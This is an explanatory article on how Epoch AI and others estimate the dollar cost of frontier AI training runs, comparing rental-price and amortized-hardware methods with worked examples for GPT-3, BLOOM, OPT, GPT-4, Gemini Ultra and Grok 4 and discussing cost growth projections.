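# Estimating the dollar cost of frontier AI training runs: Epoch AI's methods

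## Before May 2024: pricing training runs at cloud rental rates

A training run is the full process of feeding a large AI model a great deal of data while software adjusts its parameters, the numerical values that determine the model's output. The biggest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers rarely publish what they spend, so most of the dollar figures in circulation are outsiders' estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable AI models.

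Most early estimators used the rental-price method, which multiplies the hours of chip time by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) later argued for the amortized method, which adds the value the hardware loses during the run to the cost of the energy it uses. Both methods start from the same count of chip time, which is often the hardest part to determine.

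### What "the cost" refers to

AI companies seldom reveal what they spend on training, according to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's annual survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). Epoch's researchers selected 138 large models released since September 2015 for that edition and found enough information to estimate the training costs of 48. Chip counts and run lengths would show competitors what a lab can afford, which is probably reason enough to keep them private. Chip prices are also hard to find. Nvidia, the main supplier, publishes no list prices for its data-centre chips, and Ben Cottier assumed in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) that Nvidia's customers sign non-disclosure agreements.

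The cost figures that do become public tend to be vague. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. According to the blogger Willison (2025), Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Neither company explained what it was counting, which matters a lot because there are at least three reasonable ways to count the cost.

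The narrowest measure of cost covers the final training run, which produces the released model. Development cost also includes experiments, failed attempts and research staff pay. Cottier and colleagues estimate the computing for a whole project at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, excluding salaries. Acquisition cost is the up-front price of every chip, server and network switch in the cluster. It can be ten to a hundred times the cost of the run, since the developer keeps the machines and can use them for something else.

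The cost of a training run is easily confused with the purchase price of its hardware, as happened with AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program DeepMind published in 2017. *Wired* reported that the program's hardware had cost DeepMind as much as $35 million. A separate outside estimate, made in 2020 from cloud rental prices, also came to $35 million, but for the run alone. In a 2023 report for Epoch AI, Cottier treated the match as probably a coincidence and took the *Wired* figure to be the purchase price of the chips. Cottier estimated that the run cost $1.5 million, but acknowledged that this was likely too low.

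### Counting chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Estimating is easiest when the developer reports the total chip-hours. The BLOOM project, an open collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, reported 1,161,261 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip for its 2022 language model. It is nearly as good if the developer gives the number of chips and the length of the run. For example, 128 chips running for two days make 256 chip-days, or 6,144 chip-hours.

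Often neither figure is public, and the estimator has to work backwards from the amount of arithmetic in the run. The unit here is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For most language models a short formula gives the total:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers split text into word fragments called tokens. The six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, adding four more. If the developer trains on the data several times, Epoch AI counts the tokens in every pass. For models that use only part of their network for each token, it counts only the active parameters.

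OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. To convert that into chip-hours, the estimator divides by the speed the chips achieved. This is always well below the peak speed on the data sheet, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilization, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

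The estimate depends heavily on that percentage. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (June 2020), Li assumed that each of OpenAI's Nvidia V100 chips managed 28 trillion FLOP a second, about a quarter of its peak. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take one chip 355 years, or about 3.1 million chip-hours. A figure published later for the real run was close, at about 25 trillion. Using a default of 40% instead would have missed nearly half of the chip time.

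Epoch prefers to estimate compute by counting operations rather than working from hardware, because this avoids guessing the utilization. Converting that compute into a cost still requires the guess, unless the developer has reported its chip-hours.

Sometimes a developer doesn't disclose a model's parameter count, token count or hardware. Epoch AI can then estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores, which are its results on standard tests. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curves to find the compute that would normally go with the undisclosed model's scores. Epoch checks the fit by holding back some of the scores and, where possible, also considers what is known about the developer's supply of chips.

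Reading compute off the curve assumes that the undisclosed model has about the same algorithmic efficiency, or performance per FLOP, as the models used to draw it. A lab with more efficient training methods reaches the same scores with less compute, so the curve overestimates its compute and therefore its costs. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This removes the worst mismatches but can't do much about a lab whose advantage is new and secret.

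Epoch attaches a confidence label to each entry in its database. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" entry, because the information on its hardware and training time is second-hand.

### Choosing the hourly price

Once the chip-hours are settled, the rental-price method is one multiplication:

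cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* points out that the rental price already includes energy and the connections between chips, so the estimator doesn't have to price them separately. The estimator still has to choose which rental price to use, because cloud companies charge different rates for different chips, change them over time, and give discounts to customers who commit for longer.

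For Epoch's 2024 work, Cottier and colleagues collected 90 rental prices, dated 2015 to 2023, from old Amazon, Microsoft and Google price lists saved by the Internet Archive. For each model, they kept the prices for the right chip from the developer's most likely provider, which was Google Cloud for any Google lab and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI. To estimate when the developer agreed to the rental, they started from the model's publication date and subtracted the length of the training run, or 33 days (the median in their data) if they didn't know it. They subtracted two more months for preparation, then used the price closest to the resulting date. The two months were an educated guess, but the exact figure hardly mattered because the prices were so few and so stable.

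By default, Epoch used the hourly rate for a customer who commits to renting for three years, even though the typical training run in its data lasted about a month. It had asked a few cloud providers for custom quotes and found that the real price could be far below the published one. It judged the three-year rate to be the closest, on average, to what a developer would pay even on a shorter contract. The rate is therefore a stand-in for private negotiated discounts, and the evidence for it is those few quotes.

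Stanford HAI describes how the researchers filled gaps in the price list. If there was no price for the right date, they used one for the same chip and provider from another date, or if there was none, a price for the same chip from another provider. If a provider had listed no three-year rate, they calculated one from its other rates and its average discount. If the exact version of a chip was missing, they used a price for the chip in general, such as a general A100 price for the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory.

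### Why rental prices usually run high

Cloud rental prices include a profit margin that a developer doesn't pay when it owns its chips. Google is the clearest case. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs them in its own data centres. In August 2022 Google Cloud was offering 55% off the standard rate for its TPU v4 chip to customers who committed for three years. Google presumably still made money at that price, so its own researchers' use of the chips must have cost it less. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's cluster for GPT-3 as part of a partnership, and there is no reason to think that OpenAI paid the public rate either.

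Cottier and colleagues found that rental-based estimates were about twice as high on average as their amortized ones. Both figures are estimates, though, and the team could find only two models whose developers had reported both the computing resources and a cost. Those two cases support opposite conclusions.

BLOOM's developers reported spending about $3 million on the whole project. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that it cost about $1.2 million, while the rental-price method gives $2 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, the method gives $1.5 million, which is less than the $1.98 million implied by the figures in Meta's training log ($2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours). Cottier and colleagues suspect that the cluster cost more per hour than they had assumed, or that the logged rate was approximate. The argument that the method overestimates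 costs is strongest for labs that sell access to frontier systems, and neither model came from such a lab. The evidence for this bias therefore comes more from reasoning about profit margins than from measurement.

### Estimates from 2020 to 2024

Li, who worked at the cloud company Lambda, made one of the first widely read estimates. Lambda rented out a V100 for $1.50 an hour, and at that price GPT-3's 3.1 million chip-hours come to about $4.6 million. Li called $1.50 the lowest three-year rate on the market, but Cottier later described it as an on-demand price, and therefore too high for a customer of OpenAI's size.

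Cottier's January 2023 report for Epoch AI treated rental prices as an upper bound and instead spread the chip's purchase price over two years of continuous use at 35% utilization. By this method, a V100 bought for about $9,000 costs $0.52 an hour, roughly a third of Lambda's price, and training GPT-3 costs $1.1 million. Cottier applied the method to 48 systems whose Nvidia chips were known. For the full set of 124 systems, published between 2009 and 2022, the report used the general trend in chip performance per dollar.

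Combining the two approaches, Cottier found that the cost of a final training run had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold, with a 90% chance that the true rate was between 0.37 and 0.56. For the largest systems since late 2015, the cost grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6-fold. Part of the difference comes from two very expensive AlphaGo programs early in that period, which lower the measured growth rate. If spending grows from the $3.27 million cost of the most expensive run in the data, it reaches 1% of US GDP in 2032 on the faster trend and in 2047 on the slower one.

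Because other people's estimates were much higher, Cottier judged that true costs were probably twice what the chip-specific calculation gave, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 10 times that result.

The AI Index published its first training-cost estimates a few months later, in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*. The researchers used the closest rental price they could find, assumed 40% utilization where developers reported none, and marked each estimate as high, middle or low. They marked the estimate for PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, as high because Google's internal cost was probably below its public price. Stanford HAI brought in Epoch for the 2024 edition, and Cottier and Robi Rahman led the work, using the price-matching rules described above.

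| Estimate | Basis of the hourly price | GPT-3 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 2020 | Lambda's rental price | $4.6M | – |
| Epoch AI, January 2023 | Purchase price over two years | $1.1M | $3.2M |
| Stanford HAI, 2023 | Closest rental price found | $1.8M | $8.0M |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | Three-year rental price at time of training | $4.3M | $12.4M |

OpenAI published GPT-3's size and the amount of its training data, which left little room to disagree about the compute. The cost estimates still differ by a factor of four. Li and Cottier used hourly prices that differ by nearly a factor of three, and utilization accounts for most of the remaining gap between their estimates.

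The 2024 edition also included the most widely repeated estimates, $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The GPT-4 estimate is lower than the $100 million Altman had mentioned. This is a problem for a method that is supposed to overestimate costs, unless Altman was counting more than the final run. Stanford HAI warned that some developers had bought their hardware, so their true costs might differ, and announced a further Epoch study with more models and hardware prices.

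## May 2024: pricing the hardware's loss of value and its energy

Cottier and colleagues published the further study in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. To apply the amortized method, they had to work out how much value a cluster loses during a run.

Chips lose value mostly through obsolescence. New chips deliver more computing per dollar each year, so older chips must get cheaper to stay worth buying. Chips also break, but Cottier and colleagues leave this out because Nvidia covers failures under warranty. They cite BLOOM's cluster of 384 chips, which had one or two failures a week. They calculate that the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years even if every failure had destroyed one. That would still mean losing about 27% of the chips a year, roughly as much as the method allows for obsolescence, so the case for leaving failures out depends heavily on the warranty.

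### The price of a chip in a cluster

The calculation starts with the price of one chip and adds its share of the equipment around it:

acquisition cost per chip = chip price × server factor × networking factor

The server factor covers the ordinary processors, the memory, the links between chips in the same machine and the seller's markup. To estimate it, the team divided the price of Nvidia's eight-chip servers by the price of eight separate chips, which gave 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. For all other chips, including Google's TPUs, the team used the average of about 1.64. When only a whole server's price was available, the team divided it by the number of chips and did not apply the factor.

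The networking factor covers the cables and switches between servers. One estimate, from Nvidia's reference design for a cluster of H100 chips, put these at 19% of the total cost. The chips and servers make up the other 81%, so multiplying their cost by 1/0.81, or about 1.23, gives the total. A second hardware expert suggested 10–20% for A100 clusters. Cottier and colleagues used 1.23 for every cluster, though they had substantial doubts about applying it to TPUs.

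### How much value a run uses up

The method lowers the value of hardware by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, an earlier estimate of how fast AI chips were improving in performance per dollar. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 0.14 of one is a factor of 1.38. If a dollar buys 1.38 times as much computing after a year, last year's chip should sell for 1/1.38 of its old price, or 72%. This gives the chip's value when training starts:

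start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The method counts depreciation for Nvidia chips from 90 days after the chip goes on the market, to allow for delivery, and for TPUs from the date Google announces the chip. Cottier's 2023 report wrote off the whole purchase price over two years of use. Under the new method, a chip's value falls by about half in two years and never reaches zero.

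Real prices don't fall this smoothly, since chips improve in jumps when a new generation arrives. The rate also excludes one-time gains from less precise number formats, and including them would make it faster. The cost estimates aren't very sensitive to the rate. Faster depreciation means that the run uses up a larger share of the chip's value, but also that the chip was worth less when the run began. Raising the rate from 0.14 to 0.18 increased the estimates by only 10% on average.

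The exact loss during a run depends on the number of chips and the length of the run, and outsiders often don't know both. They can more often estimate chip-hours from the run's compute, so Cottier and colleagues used an approximation that needs only chip-hours:

value lost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the term in brackets converts chip-hours to chip-years. The last part, 0.14 × ln 10, is about 0.32, the yearly rate at which a chip is losing value when training starts. The formula holds that rate constant, but the real loss slows as the chip gets cheaper, so the formula slightly overstates the cost of long runs. For a year-long run, it gives a loss of 32% instead of the correct 28%. For a one-month run, the error is about 1% of the cost.

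Energy needs a separate formula:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × average share of rated power × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

Rated power is the maximum that a chip and its share of the server are designed to draw. The team assumed that Nvidia hardware draws an average of 75% of rated power during training and that TPUs draw 43%. Overhead for cooling and power distribution adds 10% in data centres owned by the largest technology companies and 25% elsewhere. The electricity price is the average industrial rate in the year the model came out.

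### A worked example: BLOOM

Cottier and colleagues publish their result for BLOOM and most of the inputs, but not the calculation. The table is a reconstruction of that calculation from the published inputs. BigScience, the collaboration that built BLOOM, started training on 11 March 2022, about 1.58 years after the A100 became available by the paper's rule.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
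| Acquisition cost per chip | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | about $30,600 |
| Value in March 2022 | $30,600 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.58) | about $18,400 |
| Chip-years | 1,161,261 ÷ 8,760 | about 132.6 |
| Value lost | $18,400 × 132.6 × 0.322 | about $0.79M |
| Energy | 885,000 kWh × $0.08 | about $0.07M |
| Total | | about $0.86M |

The energy line assumes 0.81 kilowatts of rated power per chip, an eighth of the rating of Nvidia's own A100 server, and an electricity price close to the US industrial average. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) provides a partly measured figure for comparison. It puts the chips' consumption at 433,196 kilowatt-hours and adds 256,646 for keeping the servers, network and cooling running, based on power readings from the cluster. The total of about 690,000 is a fifth lower than the formula's, a difference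 worth only about $15,000.

The paper's own estimate for BLOOM is $0.8 million in one sentence and $900,000 a few lines later. Cottier and colleagues' first version has the same mismatch. The reconstruction falls between the two figures, which may be the same number rounded differently, or the lower one may leave out energy.

The number of chip-hours is also uncertain. The project's own paper, *BLOOM* (2022), gives 1,082,990. Cottier and colleagues used a higher figure, which is almost exactly what 416 chips would accumulate over the 116 days originally planned. BigScience (2022) announced a cluster of 416 chips, but 32 of them appear to have been spares, since *BLOOM* lists 384 chips in use and four reserve servers of eight chips each. With the lower figure, the lost value falls to about $0.73 million.

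The chip price is also uncertain. The $15,000 is a 2020 price for the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, but BLOOM ran on the 80-gigabyte version. By the formula, a $15,000 chip would have been worth about $9,000 in March 2022, yet the paper lists the 40-gigabyte A100 at $12,500 that year. If the chip was holding its value better than the formula assumes, it was worth more when training began but lost value more slowly during the run, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

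### Comparing the estimates with reported costs

Cottier and colleagues derive a cost of $1.2 million from BLOOM's grant. The amortized estimate of $0.8–0.9 million is closer to that figure than the rental estimate of $1.99 million is. Because the $1.2 million is also an estimate, the comparison seems to offer only limited support for the amortized method.

BigScience had applied for 5 million chip-hours on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The grant was for machine time, so someone had to assign it a dollar value. The final run's 37% share of the project's energy is also an imperfect guide to its share of the cost, because nearly two-thirds of the project's chip-hours were on older V100s.

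BLOOM's public model page once listed the training cost as the equivalent of $7–15 million. In an edit titled *Training cost estimate*, the user teven changed this to $2–5 million "in cloud computing (including preliminary experiments)". Taking 37% of the new range gives $0.7–1.9 million. The amortized estimate is inside that range and the rental estimate is just outside it, so the comparison with BLOOM doesn't really show which method is better.

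For Meta's OPT-175B, the rental estimate was 25% below the $1.98 million implied by the training log, and the amortized estimate of $0.7 million is 65% below it. The gap probably comes from the hourly price rather than the length of the run, since the log's 793.5 hours are 33 days and *LLaMA* (2023), a later Meta paper, uses 34 days for the same run. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports the use of 992 A100s, so the log's rate of $2,500 an hour comes to about $2.52 per chip-hour, compared with about 89 cents for the amortized estimate.

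Meta may have rented the cluster it used to train OPT. *OPT 175B*, a page of notes on the training log, points out that the log is full of terms from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. If Meta did rent, its bill included a cloud company's profit margin, and an estimate of the hardware's lost value should be lower than that bill. In that case, OPT provides little evidence of how well the amortized method works for a developer that owns its chips.

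Even the $1.98 million may be too low. Zhang and colleagues describe two months of hardware failures, with at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 servers taken out of use. According to the notes, training was running only 52–59% of the time. If Meta was paying for the cluster while it stood idle, the cost was higher. An estimate of chip-hours based on a model's compute would miss this idle time.

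Both amortized estimates are too low, but within a factor of three of the figures based on the developers' reports. That makes a tenfold error unlikely for A100 clusters of a few hundred to a thousand chips. The comparison is weak evidence about GPT-4, which needed a far larger cluster, and no evidence about TPUs, which neither project used.

### Putting a price on Google's TPUs

Google rents out some of its TPUs but has never sold one, so they have no purchase price to start from. Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate and a high estimate for each version and combined them. Both start from an Nvidia chip and adjust for differences in speed and release date:

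TPU cost = Nvidia chip's cost × (TPU speed ÷ Nvidia chip's speed) × date adjustment

The date adjustment uses the same rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. It raises the estimated cost of older TPUs because computing was more expensive when Google built them.

The low estimate is based on the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's H100, which the team put at $8,665, including the chip's share of the server and network. Multiplying this by 0.28, because the TPU v4 has 28% of the H100's speed, and by 1.48, to adjust for the TPU's 2021 date, gives about $3,600. Removing the server's share leaves about $2,200 for the chip. This is probably too low, because it leaves out the cost of designing the chip, the effect of Google's smaller production volumes and the expense of working with Broadcom, Google's design partner.

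The high estimate is the price Google might have charged if it had sold the chip, judging by Nvidia chips of similar performance. For the TPU v4 this is $12,119. It is probably too high, because Nvidia's prices include a markup that Google doesn't pay on its own chips.

The two estimates differ by more than a factor of five. The team took their geometric mean, the square root of their product, and got $5,176. The estimates for the other three TPU versions also fell between $5,000 and $5,500. After applying the server and networking factors, the team estimates that a TPU v4 costs Google about $10,400. That is about a third of the $30,600 for an A100, which is only slightly faster.

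### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra change places

This assumption has a large effect on the best-known estimates. By the amortized method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Gemini Ultra $30 million. Stanford HAI had used rental prices and estimated $78 million and $191 million. GPT-4's estimate falls by about half, in line with the average difference between the methods, but Gemini Ultra's falls by a factor of more than six, which makes it the cheaper model instead of by far the more expensive one. Inflation explains little of this, because Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024) lists Epoch's amortized estimates in 2023 dollars, and Stanford HAI also adjusted its figures for inflation.

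The amortized estimate is surely closer to Google's real cost, since Google doesn't pay its own rental prices, but it depends on an uncertain chip cost. Google trained Gemini Ultra on the TPU v4, and the estimate uses $5,176 per chip, a compromise between two rough guesses. If energy was about a tenth of the $30 million total, using the low guess instead would cut the total to about $15 million, and using the high one would raise it to about $66 million. A chip cost of around $7,000 would make Gemini Ultra as expensive as GPT-4, so it isn't safe to conclude from the new ranking that Google's run was cheaper.

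### The cost of the run and the cost of the cluster

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times their amortized estimate for the run. The amortized figure is much lower because a cluster loses less than 3% of its current value each month.

The $800 million figure is more useful for judging who could afford to build a model like GPT-4. A company that wanted to own the necessary cluster would have needed roughly that much before training began, and would have been left with the hardware if the model failed. The $40 million figure is more useful for judging whether the model was worth training, because it can be compared with the money the model later earned. Neither figure is an estimate of what OpenAI paid Microsoft, which depended on the terms of their partnership.

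### Costs the method leaves out

The amortized method covers chips, servers, networking and electricity. Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the rest of the data centre, including buildings, staff and maintenance. It also leaves out the cost of acquiring training data and the interest on any loan used to buy the hardware. Interest alone could matter for a large cluster, since borrowing $800 million at 6% a year costs $4 million a month.

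A cloud company's rental prices have to cover most of these costs, but not the cost of training data. Some of the gap between the two methods is real spending that the amortized method misses, so the cloud company's profit margin is smaller than the gap. Cottier and colleagues still recommend the amortized method for frontier models when there is enough information, because large developers usually pay less than public rental rates and because the result can be split into its component costs.

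The method also counts the cost of chips only for the hours they spent training the model. In the BLOOM reconstruction, each chip had lost about $12,000 of its value before the run began. If other projects were using the chips during that time, that loss is part of their cost. But if the chips were idle, or if the owner bought them later at a price that differs from the formula's, the estimate for BLOOM leaves out part of the cost of having them ready.

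## 2024 to 2026: cost growth, uncertainty and new evidence

Cottier and colleagues used the amortized method to estimate the cost of each frontier model, which they defined as a model among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. They then plotted the logarithm of cost against publication date and fitted a straight line, which represents growth by the same factor every year. That factor was 2.4, so costs had doubled about every nine months since 2016. The new rate falls between the two in Cottier's 2023 report, which had found that costs grew threefold a year for all systems and 1.6-fold for the largest.

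### The growth rate and its revision

The paper's two versions have slightly different numbers.

| Costs used | First version, May 2024 (95% interval) | Revised version, February 2025 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized | 2.4× (2.0–3.1), 45 models | 2.4× (2.0–2.9), 41 models |
| Rental-price | 2.6× (2.1–3.2), 40 models | 2.5× (2.1–3.1), 36 models |
| Amortized, without TPUs | 2.9× (2.3–3.8), 23 models | about 3× |

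The revised range is narrower because it is a 90% interval instead of a 95% one, not because the evidence improved. Converting the first version's range of 2.0 to 3.1 into a 90% interval gives 2.0 to 2.9, the same as the revised range. Epoch AI's summary page still has the older figures, so both sets are in circulation.

Acquisition costs grew at a similar rate, 2.5× a year. Epoch AI's growth figure for the cost of hardware in leading AI supercomputers is lower, at 1.9× a year since 2019, but the two datasets don't agree well. The most expensive machine of June 2022 in the supercomputer data cost $200 million, but Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's cluster at $800 million, and GPT-4 finished training in August 2022.

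### Why the growth rate is firmer than any one estimate

If every estimate were half the true cost, doubling them all would move the fitted line up without changing its slope, so the growth rate would stay the same. For example, the method based on rental prices gives costs about twice as high as the other method but almost the same growth rate. Random errors in single estimates also tend to average out over 41 models.

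A bias that changes over time distorts the estimated growth rate. If the estimates were right in 2016 but were half the true cost by 2023, a true growth rate of about 2.65× per year would look like 2.4×.

The TPU estimates could contain a bias of this kind. Cottier and colleagues assumed that every version of the TPU cost Google about $5,000, and if newer versions cost more than that, the method understates Google's growth. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate to about 3×, a statistically significant difference in the paper's first version. But Google's costs may really have grown more slowly than other developers', so the higher rate isn't necessarily more accurate.

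The team also tested its other assumptions:

- **Depreciation:** lowering the rate from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year cut the estimates by 15% on average. An extreme rate of 0.3 raised them by 30%. Neither changed the growth rate significantly.
- **Dates:** moving the assumed dates of hardware purchase and the start of training changed the estimates by between −4% and +10%, and didn't change the growth rate.
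- **Choice of models:** using the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10 gave similar growth. Choosing models by their distance from the long-run compute trend gave slower growth, because that rule leaves out many early models.

The depreciation and date tests are less demanding than they look because they make the same change to every model, and an error shared by every model mostly cancels out of a growth rate.

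The depreciation rate may need updating for recent models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year (0.17 orders of magnitude) since 2023. That rate is within the range the team tested. However, a smooth depreciation curve fits this period badly, because performance per dollar showed almost no gains until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

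### How wrong a single estimate could be

To measure the uncertainty in a single estimate, Cottier and colleagues gave each input a range, then repeatedly drew a random value from each range and recalculated the cost. They deliberately made some ranges wide. For example, the server factor could vary from 1.3 to 2.1, well beyond the three values they had calculated.

For models trained on GPUs, the true cost has a 90% chance of being between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate. For models trained on TPUs, the range is 0.2 to 5 times. That puts GPT-4 between $12 million and $160 million and Gemini Ultra between $6 million and $150 million, so the ranges overlap almost completely. Acquisition cost is less uncertain for GPUs, at 0.5 to 2 times the estimate, because it depends on fewer inputs.

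For GPU models, the largest source of error is the number of chip-hours, which the team considers accurate to within a factor of three. For TPU models, it is the cost of the chip, which they consider accurate to within a factor of four.

The paper uses the same range for every model trained on GPUs, regardless of how much its developer disclosed. This range is probably too wide for BLOOM, whose developers reported their chip-hours, and too narrow for GPT-4. Epoch's "Speculative" label for GPT-4 allows for a much larger error than this range does.

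### The $1 billion projection

Cottier and colleagues predicted that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They started from GPT-4's $40 million and assumed growth of 2.4× a year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 3.8 years before the start of 2027:

cost at the start of 2027 = $40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The projected cost is about $0.56 billion if costs grow 2.0× a year and about $2.3 billion if they grow 2.9× a year. The uncertainty in GPT-4's cost matters even more. With growth kept at 2.4× a year, starting costs of $12 million and $160 million give projections of $0.33 billion and $4.5 billion. Across that range, the first billion-dollar run could have come any time from spring 2025 to spring 2028.

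The team thought the date might be earlier than it had projected, partly because rental prices give higher costs. It also cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

### Grok 4: two methods, one answer

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. The projected growth of 2.4× a year from GPT-4 would have given about $310 million by then, so Grok 4 was above the trend, though well within the uncertainty.

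Epoch's estimate starts from 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch worked this out from what was known about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, the chip time costs $490 million. Epoch also added the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of power, and again got $490 million.

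The match is odd, because rental prices had produced estimates twice as high on average in 2024. Electricity explains little of it, since the run's roughly 310 gigawatt-hours would cost $25 million to $62 million at the prices Epoch assumed. That leaves roughly $450 million for hardware, or about $1.80 per chip-hour, which is close to the rental price. In the BLOOM reconstruction, the hardware cost about $0.68 per chip-hour, compared with a rental price of about $1.71.

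Rental prices for the H100 may have fallen closer to the cost of owning one. Epoch also changed how it calculates depreciation. It now estimates how long the chips will take to lose their value and charges the run for its share of that time. This is closer to Cottier's 2023 method than to the 2024 formula. Either change could have closed the gap, and it isn't clear from Epoch's description of the estimate which one did.

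Both calculations use the same figure of 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement is not evidence that the figure is right. It may be too low. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have to average about 57% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, more than the 30–50% that Epoch considers typical. xAI may have used a faster, less precise number format for part of the run. If it didn't, and the chips averaged 40% of that peak, the run took about 350 million chip-hours and cost around $700 million.

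Grok 4 also shows how a changing gap between the methods can distort a growth rate. Its estimated cost of $490 million implies growth of about 2.9× a year from the amortized estimate for GPT-4, $40 million, but only about 2.2× a year from Stanford HAI's rental-price estimate for GPT-4, $78 million.

### From 2.4× to 3.5× a year

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still gave a growth rate of 2.4× a year for training costs. By November 2026, Epoch's estimate was 3.5× a year. Epoch gives no uncertainty interval for the new rate and doesn't identify the models or years it is based on.

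The higher growth rate may not come from new cost estimates. On the same page, Epoch reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Dividing that by the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, 1.49×, gives about 3.4×. The 2.4× rate covered all types of frontier model since 2016, so the change in models and dates could also explain some of the increase.

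Epoch's cost data are too sparse to settle the matter. In November 2026, Epoch AI's database had training costs for only 225 of its 3,731 models (6%), but compute estimates for 38%. The October 2025 update of the paper's data at Our World in Data includes GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and a preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but not Grok 4.

In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database over time. The record cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4's release and July 2026, or only about 2× a year. But the record can rise only when Epoch has enough information to estimate the cost of a more expensive run. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run by compute, more than a year after its release.

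If the largest training runs had kept growing by 5× a year after Grok 4, one would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. A developer may have done this without disclosing it, or final runs may have grown more slowly. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 that most of its models that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP is some evidence of slower growth.

Company budgets have grown. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and its compute spending was growing 4× a year, compared with 3× at OpenAI. A company with that budget could afford a billion-dollar run, but the total also pays for research and for running models for customers, so it isn't evidence that such a run has happened. With less than a month left before 2027, no public Epoch estimate confirms the projection.

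### The cost of developing a model

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They assumed that development used 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run, with a median of 2.2.

The evidence for that range comes from only a few projects. The smaller versions of GPT-3 add 14% to the compute of the largest one, but this is a minimum because it leaves out failures and other experiments. In the BLOOM project, smaller models used about 63% of the compute, which makes the total 2.7 times the final run. OPT's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. The upper limit of 4 is a guess that allows for several large experiments.

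To estimate staff costs, the team started with the number of people credited on each model: 25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. It assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the model, with a range from 5% to 80%, except for Gemini Ultra, where it set a separate workload for each role. It put median pay at $330,000 a year, including company shares. On these assumptions, research staff account for 29–49% of development cost. Gemini Ultra has the highest share, which the team considers unusual because Google gets its own chips cheaply and the long list of contributors may exaggerate the number of staff.

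The team puts the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. If hardware was 47–65% of the total, as the paper found across the four models, developing GPT-4 cost roughly $140–190 million. That would fit Altman's "more than $100 million" if he meant development and not just the final run.

### Final runs as a share of company spending

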